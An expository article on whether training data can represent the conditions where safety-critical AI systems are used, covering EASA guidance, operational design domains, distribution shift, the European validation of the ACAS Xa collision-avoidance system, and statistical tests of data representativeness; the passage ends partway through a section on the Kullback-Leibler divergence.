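# Can training data be guaranteed to represent the place where a safety-critical AI system is used?

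## What representative data means and why a test result depends on it

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that finds a runway in a camera image, an engineer collects images, marks the runway in each one, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the marks. The engineer does not write rules for what a runway looks like. The adjusted function, called a model, then processes unmarked images. Developers now use machine learning in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, target recognition and driving. They often gather the examples in one country, while the customer uses the product in another.

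How well a model works depends on how closely its training examples resemble the conditions in which it is used. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and the conditions of use. Aviation regulators want developers to show that their data are representative, which is a narrower demand than showing that there is no such shift.

### From a sample to an error rate

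Training uses pairs, each made up of an input, such as an image or a radar track, and a label, which is the right answer for that input. A cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and the learning algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to reduce that distance. A large model can reproduce its training examples but still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some pairs back. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for three separate sets: a training set to adjust the internal numbers, a validation set to tune design choices such as the number of layers in a neural network, and a test set to measure the result. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two.

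The share of test inputs that the model gets wrong is an estimate. Write P(x) for how often input x occurs where the developer gathered the data, and e(x) for the chance that the model gets x wrong. The error rate at home is then a sum over all inputs:

R(P) = Σ P(x) · e(x)

If the test inputs are independent draws from P, the measured share of mistakes approaches R(P) as the number of tests grows. Twenty mistakes in 10,000 tests give 0.2%, with a 95% margin of roughly ±0.09 percentage points. A million tests would shrink the margin to about ±0.009 points. But in the country of use, inputs occur with different frequencies, Q(x), and the error rate is R(Q) = Σ Q(x) · e(x). The extra 990,000 tests make the estimate of R(P) more precise, but they provide little information about errors on inputs that occur in the country of use and are rare in P, and none about errors on inputs that are absent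 from P.

Samples should also be independent. Ten thousand video frames from twenty landings count more like twenty samples than ten thousand, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

EASA says a model generalises if it performs well on "unseen data", and a note adds that unseen data come from the same distribution as the training set. "Unseen data" therefore means new samples from the same source. EASA uses a separate term, out-of-distribution data, for data from a new source, and warns that data from a different time, under different conditions or in a different environment are likely to be out-of-distribution. Under that wording, a developer who takes a system abroad should expect out-of-distribution inputs until someone shows otherwise.

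### The operational design domain

A developer needs a description of the place of use before claiming that data match it. In aviation and driving, this description is the operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions in which the designers intend the system, or its learned part, to work. The idea came from the car industry. EASA's version lists the range and distribution of each operating parameter, along with dependencies between parameters, such as when the value of one changes the permitted range of another.

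In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort the parameters into environmental ones (temperature, wind, dust, image brightness), operational ones (altitude, speed, pitch) and those of system health, such as whether a sensor has failed. Their example is a learned component for take-off, with a declared domain of Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will have to raise the limit to something like Mach 0.5 when they discover this in operation. The model inside the component covers a smaller range of altitudes, starting at sea level, because there are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on. Amsterdam's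 Schiphol airport is about 11 feet below sea level, so a model with that restriction would be outside its domain there simply because it lacked training records.

A speed above the limit is easy to spot. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that are harder to spot because they sit inside every declared range, but that would have counted as outside if the designers had listed one more parameter. For example, if the ODD of a landing camera specifies brightness, contrast and blur but omits snow on the ground, an image of a snow-covered runway on a bright day can pass every check.

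Such omissions are hard to avoid. Christensen, Köster and colleagues point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) that an ODD is always an approximation of real conditions. Experts usually write it early in development. Some ranges are obvious, but the links between parameters can be almost impossible to state in advance when they depend on something as complicated as weather. Developers then check their data against the declared ODD, so a data set can match an ODD that describes Arizona and still be wrong for Norway.

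### Representativeness and completeness

EASA treats representativeness and completeness as separate properties. A data set is representative if its data occur in the proportions expected in the ODD, and complete if it covers all relevant combinations of conditions there, however rare.

Suppose an operational design domain (ODD) for landings has two parameters, day or night and clear or fog, and one landing in 20,000 happens in fog at night. A random sample of 10,000 landings is representative, but it has about a 61% chance of containing no foggy night. In that case it is incomplete, and the test error can't show how the model performs on foggy nights. If the developer instead collects 2,500 landings for each of the four combinations, the set is complete and shows how the model performs in each condition. However, it is unrepresentative because foggy nights appear 5,000 times as often as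 they do in operation, so the plain average of the model's errors is not a sound estimate of its error rate in actual use.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the second situation. The simulated encounters it examined covered about 90% of the altitude bins in the ODD but failed one of two statistical comparisons with the intended distribution.

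Measuring either property is harder than defining it. A developer can count the data collected at each altitude or time of day, but EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background in an image. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), the result of a two-year project to find workable methods for EASA, drew on more than 80 references and tested a selection of tools on tables, images and speech. None of the tools measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all of them produced results that needed expert interpretation. Any claim that data are representative therefore depends partly on expert judgement.

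### Covariate shift and concept shift

The frequencies of inputs can change between two places, and so can the right answers. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) separates these changes in the usual way, by factoring the joint distribution of inputs x and answers y as P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x). In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't, so each kind of input becomes more or less common while its right answer stays the same. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer.

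The take-off component gives an aviation example of covariate shift. Suppose its developer trains it on an airline's passenger flights, and then an airport with heavy cargo traffic installs it. Fast, heavy take-offs become common, but the correct output for a given weight, speed and altitude stays the same because the same physics applies.

Concept shift occurs when the right answer for the same input changes. An army might train a classifier to mark armoured vehicles as friendly or hostile in a theatre where only the enemy drives a certain tank, then lend it to an ally that drives the same tank. The right answer for an identical image would then change from hostile to friendly, because it depends on who is driving the tank, which the image doesn't show. If the army had used the classifier only to identify the type of tank and had relied on another source for allegiance, there would have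 been no concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a non-military example. Whether an article counts as local news depends on where the newspaper is, which the article's text may not reveal.

Covariate shift and concept shift call for different evidence. Unlabelled recordings from the new country can reveal a covariate shift, since they show which inputs occur there and how often. They cannot reveal a concept shift such as the tank problem, because the pictures look right. Detecting that requires correct answers from the new setting. The distinction between the two shifts breaks down if a vehicle type never appeared in the training country, because there is no old answer to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the standard measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the inputs of two settings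 do not overlap. The paper redefines the measure so that developers can estimate it from finite samples of both settings, which means they still need a sample from the new one.

### What changes at a border

The country where a landing camera is used matters only through the conditions that differ between countries, and many of those conditions also vary within a single country.

Operating conditions can depart from the training data even when a system stays at the same airport. EASA lists the use of different cameras in design and in operation among the sources of error in data, and a maintenance crew can cause that shift by fitting a new camera. If a model was trained on summer images, its inputs undergo a covariate shift in January. The environment also drifts away from the training data over longer periods, and EASA wants developers to watch for this after approval. Traffic changes when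 an airline buys new aircraft or an airport opens to freight. Accents follow nationality fairly closely, and one of the MLEAP test cases, a program that transcribes air traffic control instructions in English, had to cope with French and Chinese accents, among others. But international flights bring foreign accents into every large airport, so the country is only a rough guide to the accents a system must handle.

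An adversary differs from other sources of change, such as weather, because an adversary may study the model and choose inputs that it handles badly. EASA gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid reports an object that is not there. Seasons and traffic have a distribution that developers can sample, at least in principle. A sample of past attacks records only the tactics used at the time, and adversaries may change their tactics once the model is published or even just used.

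Whether a system works in a given country is too coarse a question for an engineer. Moving it between two airports on either side of a border may require no new data if the aircraft, cameras and climate are the same, while moving it between two airports in one large country may require a lot. A border crossing is still a useful warning, because many conditions tend to change together, including some that nobody wrote into the operational design domain (ODD).

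### How a small shift in the mix changes the error rate

Suppose a model errs on 20% of one kind of input and 0.1% of all others. That kind makes up 0.5% of cases at home and 30% abroad.

| Kind of input | Error rate | Share at home | Contribution at home | Share abroad | Contribution abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.0995% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Rare | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 30% | 6.0% |
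| All inputs | | 100% | about 0.2% | 100% | about 6.1% |

The total error rises thirtyfold even though the model hasn't changed. The home test's result of 0.2% was correct for home.

A developer who knows the foreign mix can estimate the foreign total from the home results by weighting each test case by Q(x)/P(x). A rare case counts 60 times (30% divided by 0.5%) and a common case about 0.7 times. But 10,000 home tests include only about 50 rare cases, with about 10 mistakes. With so few cases, the true error rate behind the measured 20% could be anywhere between about 9% and 31%, so the estimate for the foreign total ranges from about 3% to about 9%.

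Even that range depends on three generous assumptions. The first is that the model gets 20% of the rare kind wrong abroad, as it did at home, but a concept shift would change that rate. The second is that someone recorded which inputs belong to the rare kind, which nobody did in the snow example. The third is that the rare kind occurs at home. If it doesn't, there are no examples to reweight, and the home data are compatible with any total error rate abroad from 0.07% to just over 30%.

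### What "guaranteed" can mean

In certification, a guarantee about data usually means that the developer followed an agreed process and can document it. EASA's version, learning assurance, consists of "planned and systematic actions" that substantiate, "at an adequate level of confidence", that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model generalises sufficiently. EASA's wording seems to have softened. Its first draft, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), described the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that training on samples would carry over to unseen operational data. At the same point in the 2024 text, EASA wrote of "an adequate level of confidence". EASA leaves open how to quantify representativeness, as Stefani and colleagues note, so two developers could follow the process and apply different thresholds. For now the text is guidance, and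 EASA (2026) put a third issue out for comment until 12 August 2026.

A guarantee can also be a statistical bound. EASA asks for this kind too, requiring a statement that, with probability above 1 − δ, the error in operation differs from the error in development by less than ε. The probability is taken over data sets drawn from the same input space, so the bound is no longer justified if the distribution changes.

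People outside the profession are likely to think "guaranteed" means that no failure can occur, which is stronger than what engineers mean by it. The closest engineers come to this is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model's output satisfies some property for every input in a stated range. The proof can be sound and still not cover snow if the stated range excludes it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports a review of certification methods in which formal verification, monitoring during use and architectural limits each met only some of the certification objectives. EASA does not require zero failures. If an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance, EASA expects the applicant to minimise the residual risk and then mitigate what remains.

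## An American collision-avoidance system tested on European air traffic

Between 2020 and 2022, European engineers tested whether a collision-avoidance system tuned mostly on American air traffic would work over Europe. They had radar recordings of European traffic and could compare the new system with an older one already in service. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, published the results in a report for EASA, *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022).

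Regulators worldwide require large commercial aircraft to carry the older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, the crew first hear a traffic advisory, which is a warning, and then a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, in 2009, and engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped design it. ACAS Xa is the version meant to replace TCAS.

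### How ACAS X produces its advice

TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies a large collection of hand-written rules. Changing those rules is slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 made only a few changes and took nearly six years to develop and validate. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table computed in advance.

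Engineers start with a probabilistic model of flight. For each situation s (how far apart the aircraft are in altitude, how fast each is climbing, how soon they will pass) and each possible advisory a, the model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the aircraft will be in situation s′ a moment later. It accounts for unexpected manoeuvres and differences in how pilots respond.

The engineers then assign costs. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a cost. So does starting an alert, strengthening it or reversing it from "climb" to "descend". Ending an alert earns a small reward. A computer combines the costs with the probabilities to find the expected total cost of each advisory:

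Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

C(s, a) is the immediate cost, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in the next situation. This is a Markov decision process, and the aircraft carries its solution as a table. Once a second, the system uses its sensors to estimate the situation as a set of weighted possibilities, which allows for error. It then uses the table to find the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

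ACAS Xa is therefore an optimised table, not a trained neural network, although other researchers have built neural versions of such tables. ACAS Xa still depends on representative data because its table is optimal only for the motion model and penalties that the engineers chose. They chose the penalties by testing the system on simulated and recorded traffic.

Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of this tuning over fifteen months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it did so ten times within 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. Early versions also told too many pilots to climb or descend when levelling off would have been enough, so the team added a penalty for advice that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing.

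The traffic behind these decisions was mostly American. The team judged alerts using more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters from 21 busy US terminal areas. About half of the US alerts came from one procedure, in which an aircraft flying visually passes 500 feet above or below one flying on instruments. Holland and colleagues say this procedure is rare outside the United States, but their data gave them good reason to target it, and they cut its alerts by 67%. They also targeted levelling off 1,000 feet from another aircraft, which is a frequent cause of alerts in Europe too.

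### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Near collisions, unlike alerts, are too rare to study from recordings. *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe* (Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues, 2022) says that engineers would need about 1,000 mid-air collisions to detect changes of a fraction of a percent in safety. Engineers instead use an encounter model, a statistical model built from radar records that generates realistic close approaches between aircraft. They simulate each encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system and calculate the risk ratio, which is the near-collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. A risk ratio of 5% means that the system removes 95% of the near collisions.

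The American version, the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Encounter Model (LLCEM), is based on US radar data from December 2007 to August 2008, covering more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. "Correlated" means that both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control, so a controller may already have told a pilot to turn or climb. The model first samples the positions and speeds of the two aircraft at their closest point, then works outwards from that moment, sampling changes in speed, turn and climb for each second.

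In 2009, Lincoln Laboratory used this model to test TCAS and compared the results with those from the European model of the time. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reported that American aircraft had an encounter every 61 flight hours and European aircraft every 432. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the American encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones. An aircraft's altitude is harder for TCAS to predict when it is climbing or descending.

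| Risk ratio of TCAS version 7.0 | US model | Older European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots respond | 1.61% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 23.1% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 23.1% |

In the last two rows, the same software fails to prevent roughly twice the share of near collisions on the European model as on the American one. Espindle and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller share of level flight in Europe, and their figures allow a rough check. Against an aircraft without TCAS, the American risk ratio was 10.81% when that aircraft flew level (70% of cases) and 16.10% when it didn't (30%). Using the European share of level flight, 35–55%, raises the average to only 13–14%. This covariate shift therefore explains less than a fifth of the gap between 12.46% and 23.1%.

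The rest of the gap must come from other differences, including some in how the traffic was modelled. The European radar data came from southern England and France and included more traffic near airports. The older European model also allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre per encounter, while the American one allowed changes at any moment. Because both the traffic and the modelling method differed, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to European traffic.

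The risk ratio leaves out how often encounters happen, so a lower ratio doesn't mean safer airspace either. On these figures, if no other aircraft carried TCAS, the United States would have about four times as many near collisions per flight hour as Europe, despite its lower risk ratio.

### Building a European model

By the time ACAS Xa was ready for Europe, the earlier European models were more than a decade old. Controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles the upper airspace of Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, said that aircraft now flew higher, their speeds varied more, and new ground software helped controllers resolve conflicts earlier. The number of navigation points in the centre's system had risen from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years.

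EUROCONTROL therefore built a new model, the CAFE Revised Encounter Model for Europe (CREME). It used over 12 million flight hours of radar data from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of it from the first two years. The data came from six air navigation services covering Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Switzerland and the UK. Dean and colleagues started from the American model's structure and made these changes:

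- Where a recording included a TCAS resolution advisory, an algorithm removed the pilot's response to it. Otherwise the model would have learned flights that TCAS had already altered.
- Whether each aircraft was under air traffic control replaced the class of airspace as a variable, since control directly affects how aircraft keep apart.
- Aircraft fell into classes by engine type and weight, each with limits on speed, altitude, climb and turn. The American model has no such classes.
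- The altitude bands changed from five to six, with new boundaries. Some bins became very narrow, to pick out common situations such as level flight and parallel tracks.
- Vertical speed now depended on the distance to the nearest standard altitude, because aircraft tend to level off there.
- The angle of approach replaced the bearing between the aircraft, and the model drew the miss distances first. The reordering left the correlations as they were and made it easier to request particular kinds of encounter.
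- The team added a simple wind model, which the ACAS Xa validation did not use, and loitering flight patterns for a separate drone variant.

Even 12 million hours of data contained few very close passes. For the safety version of CREME, the team therefore treated every encounter with a horizontal miss of less than half a nautical mile as if the miss had been under 500 feet, reasoning that only luck separated the wider misses from the closer ones. This assumption is plausible for TCAS and ACAS Xa because they give only vertical advice. The team dropped it for drone systems that can also turn.

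The team compared 20,000 encounters generated by CREME with real ones on altitude, speed, miss distance and other variables, and found the distributions reasonably close. Lincoln Laboratory ran CREME encounters through its own simulator and commented on their realism, and the team then corrected the share of encounters with extreme vertical speeds. CREME still produced fewer level-offs than occur in real traffic, and level-offs cause many alerts.

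### The European test of ACAS Xa

Europe had been preparing for this test since at least 2013, when SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, was studying ACAS X. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the programme, set up a framework for judging ACAS Xa with encounter models. Its 2015 criteria required ACAS Xa to reduce the risk ratio by at least 5% compared with TCAS. In early simulations with an older European model, ACAS Xa was typically about 40% safer than TCAS.

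A joint American and European technical standard followed in autumn 2018, when, according to SKYbrary's *ACAS Xa*, the American results were positive and the European evaluation was still to come. The avionics company Honeywell also tested earlier versions of the tracking software on European data within the SESAR programme, and the developers used the results to improve it. EUROCONTROL ran the 2018 version on 4,188 encounters from radar recordings and found clear differences from TCAS on most measures. The final test used a later revision, change proposal 1 (CP1), which the FAA had included in a technical standard in February 2020.

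EUROCONTROL simulated the same encounters with ACAS Xa CP1 and with TCAS version 7.1. To assess safety, it generated nine million encounters from CREME, which it equates to about thirty billion flight hours. The sets used to calculate the overall risk ratio contained 3,835 near collisions before either system intervened. To assess nuisance alerts, it mainly used 1,628 encounters taken directly from the radar recordings. The engineers looked mainly for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS.

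The 30 billion hours come from the same recordings as the 12 million, so they add less evidence than the difference in size suggests. The safety model used only 22,876 real encounters. Under the half-mile assumption, about one in six of those would have passed within 500 feet by chance. Nine million encounters at that rate correspond to roughly 29 billion hours. The simulation recombines features of the recorded encounters, so it makes the estimate more precise, as a larger test set would, but does not add kinds of encounter missing from the recordings. EUROCONTROL warns that a long run may recreate "essentially the same type of encounter again and again".

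ACAS Xa mostly performed well. Where the table gives a range, the better figure applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position (ADS-B Out).

| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa CP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all altitudes | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores the advice | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000–13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
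| Resolution advisories in the radar data | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that triggered corrective advice | 97% | 85% |
| Vertical deviations over 300 feet, other aircraft unequipped | 71 | 99 |

The system greatly reduced alerts in European traffic, as it had in American traffic. Holland and colleagues give the American reduction as 59% in one place and 50% in another. EUROCONTROL measured a 60% reduction, even though the 500-foot procedure that causes so many American alerts is rare in Europe. When one aircraft levelled off 1,000 feet from another in level flight, the reduction was 86%.

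EUROCONTROL found that the system's risk ratio was 16–24% lower than TCAS's on the European model, while Holland and colleagues had reported a 59% reduction on the American one (1.48% against 3.60%). The traffic alone may not explain the difference, because the American figure is for a 2013 prototype and the two tests used different encounter models. But a European authority that had adopted the American percentage would have expected more than twice the improvement that EUROCONTROL found.

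The CREME model and the radar recordings also produced different results in places. Alerts fell by 45% in the model and 60% in the recordings, probably in part because the model generates too few level-offs. Against unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa caused 39% more large vertical deviations in the recordings but 31% fewer in the model. EUROCONTROL trusted the recordings, because generating encounters leaves more room for distortion.

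### Where ACAS Xa did worse

In the European test, ACAS Xa was slightly less safe than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and both pilots obeyed it. EUROCONTROL traced the problem to vertical chases, in which both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. In some of these, ACAS Xa told a pilot to level off after crossing the other aircraft's altitude, which brought the two closer together. The team generated 6.6 million of its nine million encounters in this category to be sure of such a small effect.

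The difference is statistically significant at over 99% confidence, but it is at most 0.1 percentage points, and EUROCONTROL says its models can't meaningfully distinguish risk ratios that close.

EUROCONTROL argued that the weakness was tolerable. ACAS Xa loses at most 0.1 percentage points when both pilots obey, but gains 1.8 points (3.9% minus 2.1%) when one doesn't. The gain outweighs the loss if more than about one pilot in 18 fails to follow the advice, and EUROCONTROL says that operational studies suggest a higher share than that. But the 1.8 points are an average over all altitudes. In EUROCONTROL's summary of results, the improvement ranges from 5% to 47%. If the gain in this altitude band were near the bottom of that range, far more pilots would have to ignore the advice for the gain to outweigh the loss.

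ACAS Xa also failed a second top-priority criterion, SESAR's target that at least 95% of very close encounters should trigger corrective advice. The radar data contained 86 such encounters. ACAS Xa gave no corrective advice in 13 of them, and TCAS gave none in two. The aircraft in these encounters were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no substantial increase in collision risk. The American and European standards groups accepted the result as part of the trade-off for fewer alerts.

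EUROCONTROL recommended treating ACAS Xa CP1 as acceptable for European operations. It also asked for close monitoring from the first flights, an assessment of whether to encourage ADS-B Out on smaller aircraft, and training material telling crews that some very close encounters will produce no alert.

### Pilots and sensors that vary

Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) criticises this way of testing in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, arguing that validation studies have relied on huge numbers of encounters but given limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots. In an agent-based simulation, each pilot, sensor and aircraft is a separate component with its own random behaviour, so repeating one encounter many times gives a range of outcomes.

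The criticism applies to EUROCONTROL's main runs. Every simulated pilot waited five seconds after the first advisory, accelerated at 0.25 g and settled at 1,500 feet per minute. Real pilots are slower, rougher or sometimes unresponsive. When both aircraft were equipped and both pilots obeyed, the risk ratio was below 0.2% for either system. When one pilot ignored the advice, it rose at least tenfold, to 2.1% for ACAS Xa and 3.9% for TCAS.

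Sensor error also affected the results. EUROCONTROL repeated the tests with the largest surveillance errors that the standard allows. In these runs, ACAS Xa performed 39% worse than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet against aircraft without ADS-B Out, at 94% confidence. A shortage of computing resources limited the number of runs.

EUROCONTROL was aware of the problem. The simulator it used, CAVEAT, is agent-based, and Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)*, presented it as a way to address uncertainty in TCAS and ACAS X. CAVEAT can accept more varied pilot models, but EUROCONTROL did not use them in this validation, reasoning that there were too many possible combinations to test. It checked ideal behaviour carefully and then a few degraded cases. That seems reasonable for choosing between two systems tested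 in the same way, but it is weaker support for the absolute risk ratios. EUROCONTROL estimates that TCAS reduces European mid-air collisions from about one every three years to one every ten, a ratio of about 30%, whereas the simulated ratio was 4.9%.

### What the European test assumed

EUROCONTROL's results are local evidence, meaning test results gathered in the setting where the system will be used. They support the claim that, on traffic like that in the recordings, ACAS Xa prevents more near collisions than TCAS overall and interrupts pilots far less often. The recordings came from nine European countries, with none from Spain, Italy, Greece or Scandinavia, and the model leaves out encounters in which neither aircraft is under air traffic control.

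For the test, EUROCONTROL also assumed that traffic would stay much as it was in 2015 and 2016, and it modelled no future operations. It noted that total traffic in 2022 was similar because the pandemic had held back growth.

The previous European encounter model did not adequately represent some dangerous encounters, according to EUROCONTROL. In these encounters, TCAS version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse its advice when one aircraft didn't follow it, a flaw that investigators linked to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. EUROCONTROL was somewhat reassured by separate stress tests, in which ACAS Xa handled such encounters better than TCAS did.

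Some evidence still came from America. Too few European encounters involved three or more aircraft to build a reliable model, so EUROCONTROL relied on American simulations for those. It also accepted the FAA's final validation of the surveillance and tracking software, reasoning that tracking problems are the same worldwide. Developers had tested that software on tens of thousands of flight hours, far fewer than the billions simulated to test the system's advice. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment had been in surveillance and tracking, and they took more than a year to find and fix.

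## Collision-avoidance networks and the tests applied to their data

The version of ACAS X that EUROCONTROL tested looks up its advice in a table. Other engineers have trained neural networks to reproduce such tables, and EASA's guidance on machine learning covers trained networks. The guidance lists the properties that data should have but sets no thresholds for meeting them. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have therefore used these networks to work out how the data might be tested.

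### What EASA asks developers to show

EASA numbers its objectives, and four of them deal with whether data match the operational design domain (ODD):

- DA-04 applies before any data collection. The developer writes down quality requirements, including how complete, representative and independent the data sets must be.
- Under DM-07, the developer checks the data against those requirements while collecting and preparing them.
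- Under DM-08, the developer confirms at the end that the test set covers the whole ODD, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- Under LM-16, the developer confirms that testing of the trained model is complete. This includes measuring performance across all pairs of ODD parameters, such as every altitude band combined with every speed band.

EASA suggests using standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test, to check representativeness for simple quantities such as altitude or time of day. To check completeness, it suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into cells and counting the data points in each. EASA says that samples should follow "the right distribution", but also that developers will have great difficulty getting reliable information about that distribution.

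A separate objective, RU-01, covers reuse. A developer who builds an existing model into a new product should first assess whether the old and new ODDs are compatible, because a model used in a different ODD may perform badly. An airline that takes an unchanged aircraft to another country isn't building a new product, so RU-01 would not obviously apply to it.

EASA (2026), a summary for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, dates the proposed third issue of EASA's guidance to 3 June 2026 and still lists representativeness among the controls expected on data. The new issue renumbers the objectives and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which EASA expects that no human may be present. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* traces the completeness check in LM-16 to a new objective, SUR-DA-14, but leaves DA-04, DM-07 and DM-08 out of the comparison,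 so it doesn't show whether the wording on data has changed. Neither issue is binding, and the DLR engineers kept to the second because the third was still a draft.

### Two early trials

EASA tried its own approach with the avionics company Collins Aerospace in a 2023 project called ForMuLA, which used a model that predicts how much working life a part has left. The ODD prescribed a bell curve for the time an aircraft spends in each kind of flying, and the team compared the data with that curve using the chi-squared test and three others.

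The test either passed or failed the data. According to Stefani and colleagues, the ForMuLA team found that it could fail data that looked like a good match on a graph. Changing the significance level could change the result, but the developer would then have to justify the new level. The test was less reliable when bins had few or no expected data points.

The ForMuLA team also checked completeness by dividing the ODD into cells and looking for enough examples in each. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that the team demonstrated this only on a simple grid of mission types against operating environments and judged the result by eye.

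The other trial, the MLEAP project, used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, as its test case for tabular data. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) lists more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, from technical requirements to how a team runs its development. None of the tools the project tried could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors. On speech data, the methods gave no helpful results. The consortium recommends that developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect, then use the trained model's behaviour to find where the data need adjusting.

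### The networks and their data

ACAS Xu can direct a drone to turn as well as to climb or descend, which makes its table very large. The raw tables behind ACAS X take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the horizontal part of the ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it exceeded two gigabytes. A current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network that gives the same answers can be far smaller than the table.

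The full systems are complicated, so researchers usually work with two simplified, open-source versions. The Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VCAS) advises climbing or descending. Its inputs are the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the time to their closest approach and the previous advisory. The Horizontal Collision Avoidance System (HCAS) advises turning left or right. It uses the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), both aircraft's speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Each network scores every possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the best score.

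In a study published in August 2026, Stefani and colleagues applied EASA's representativeness objectives to 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of these systems. Each simulated encounter began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and the aircraft started its avoidance manoeuvre at about 30 seconds. Nobody had designed the simulations to be representative, and the team used them to demonstrate a method, so the scores are weak evidence of whether HCAS or VCAS is safe. Many rows are successive moments from the same encounter, so the data amount to far fewer than 1.97 million independent samples.

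### Why chi-squared rejects a near-perfect match

The chi-squared test divides a parameter's range into k bins and compares the number of rows in each bin with the number that the target distribution predicts:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·tᵢ)² / (n·tᵢ)

Here n is the total number of rows, Oᵢ is the number of rows in bin i, and tᵢ is the share that the target assigns to that bin. If the data come from the target, random scatter makes χ² about k − 1 on average. With 100 bins that average is 99, and only 5% of such samples would have a χ² above about 123, so the usual rule is to reject the data if χ² exceeds that value.

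Suppose that the true share in each bin is dᵢ, which differs slightly from tᵢ. The average value of χ² is then roughly

(k − 1) + n · Σ (dᵢ − tᵢ)² / tᵢ

The second term grows in proportion to the number of rows. If the target puts 1% of the data in each of 100 bins, but the data have 1.01% in half of the bins and 0.99% in the other half, the sum is 0.0001. With 10,000 rows, the second term is 1, so χ² is about 100 and the data will usually pass. With 1.97 million rows, it is 197, so χ² is about 296 and the data fail decisively.

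The test result is correct, because the data do differ from the target. But a developer needs to know whether the difference is large enough to matter, and a discrepancy of one part in a hundred probably isn't. If developers had to pass the test, they could also improve their chances by collecting less data.

Stefani and colleagues saw this effect with the time to closest approach in VCAS. The simulator recorded each encounter at a fixed rate as the time ran down, so the values were almost perfectly uniform, as the target required. The chi-squared test still rejected them for every number of bins the team used, and more bins made the result worse.

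### Measuring the size of the mismatch

Stefani and colleagues therefore used two measures of how far the data are from the target. The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ tᵢ · ln(tᵢ / dᵢ)

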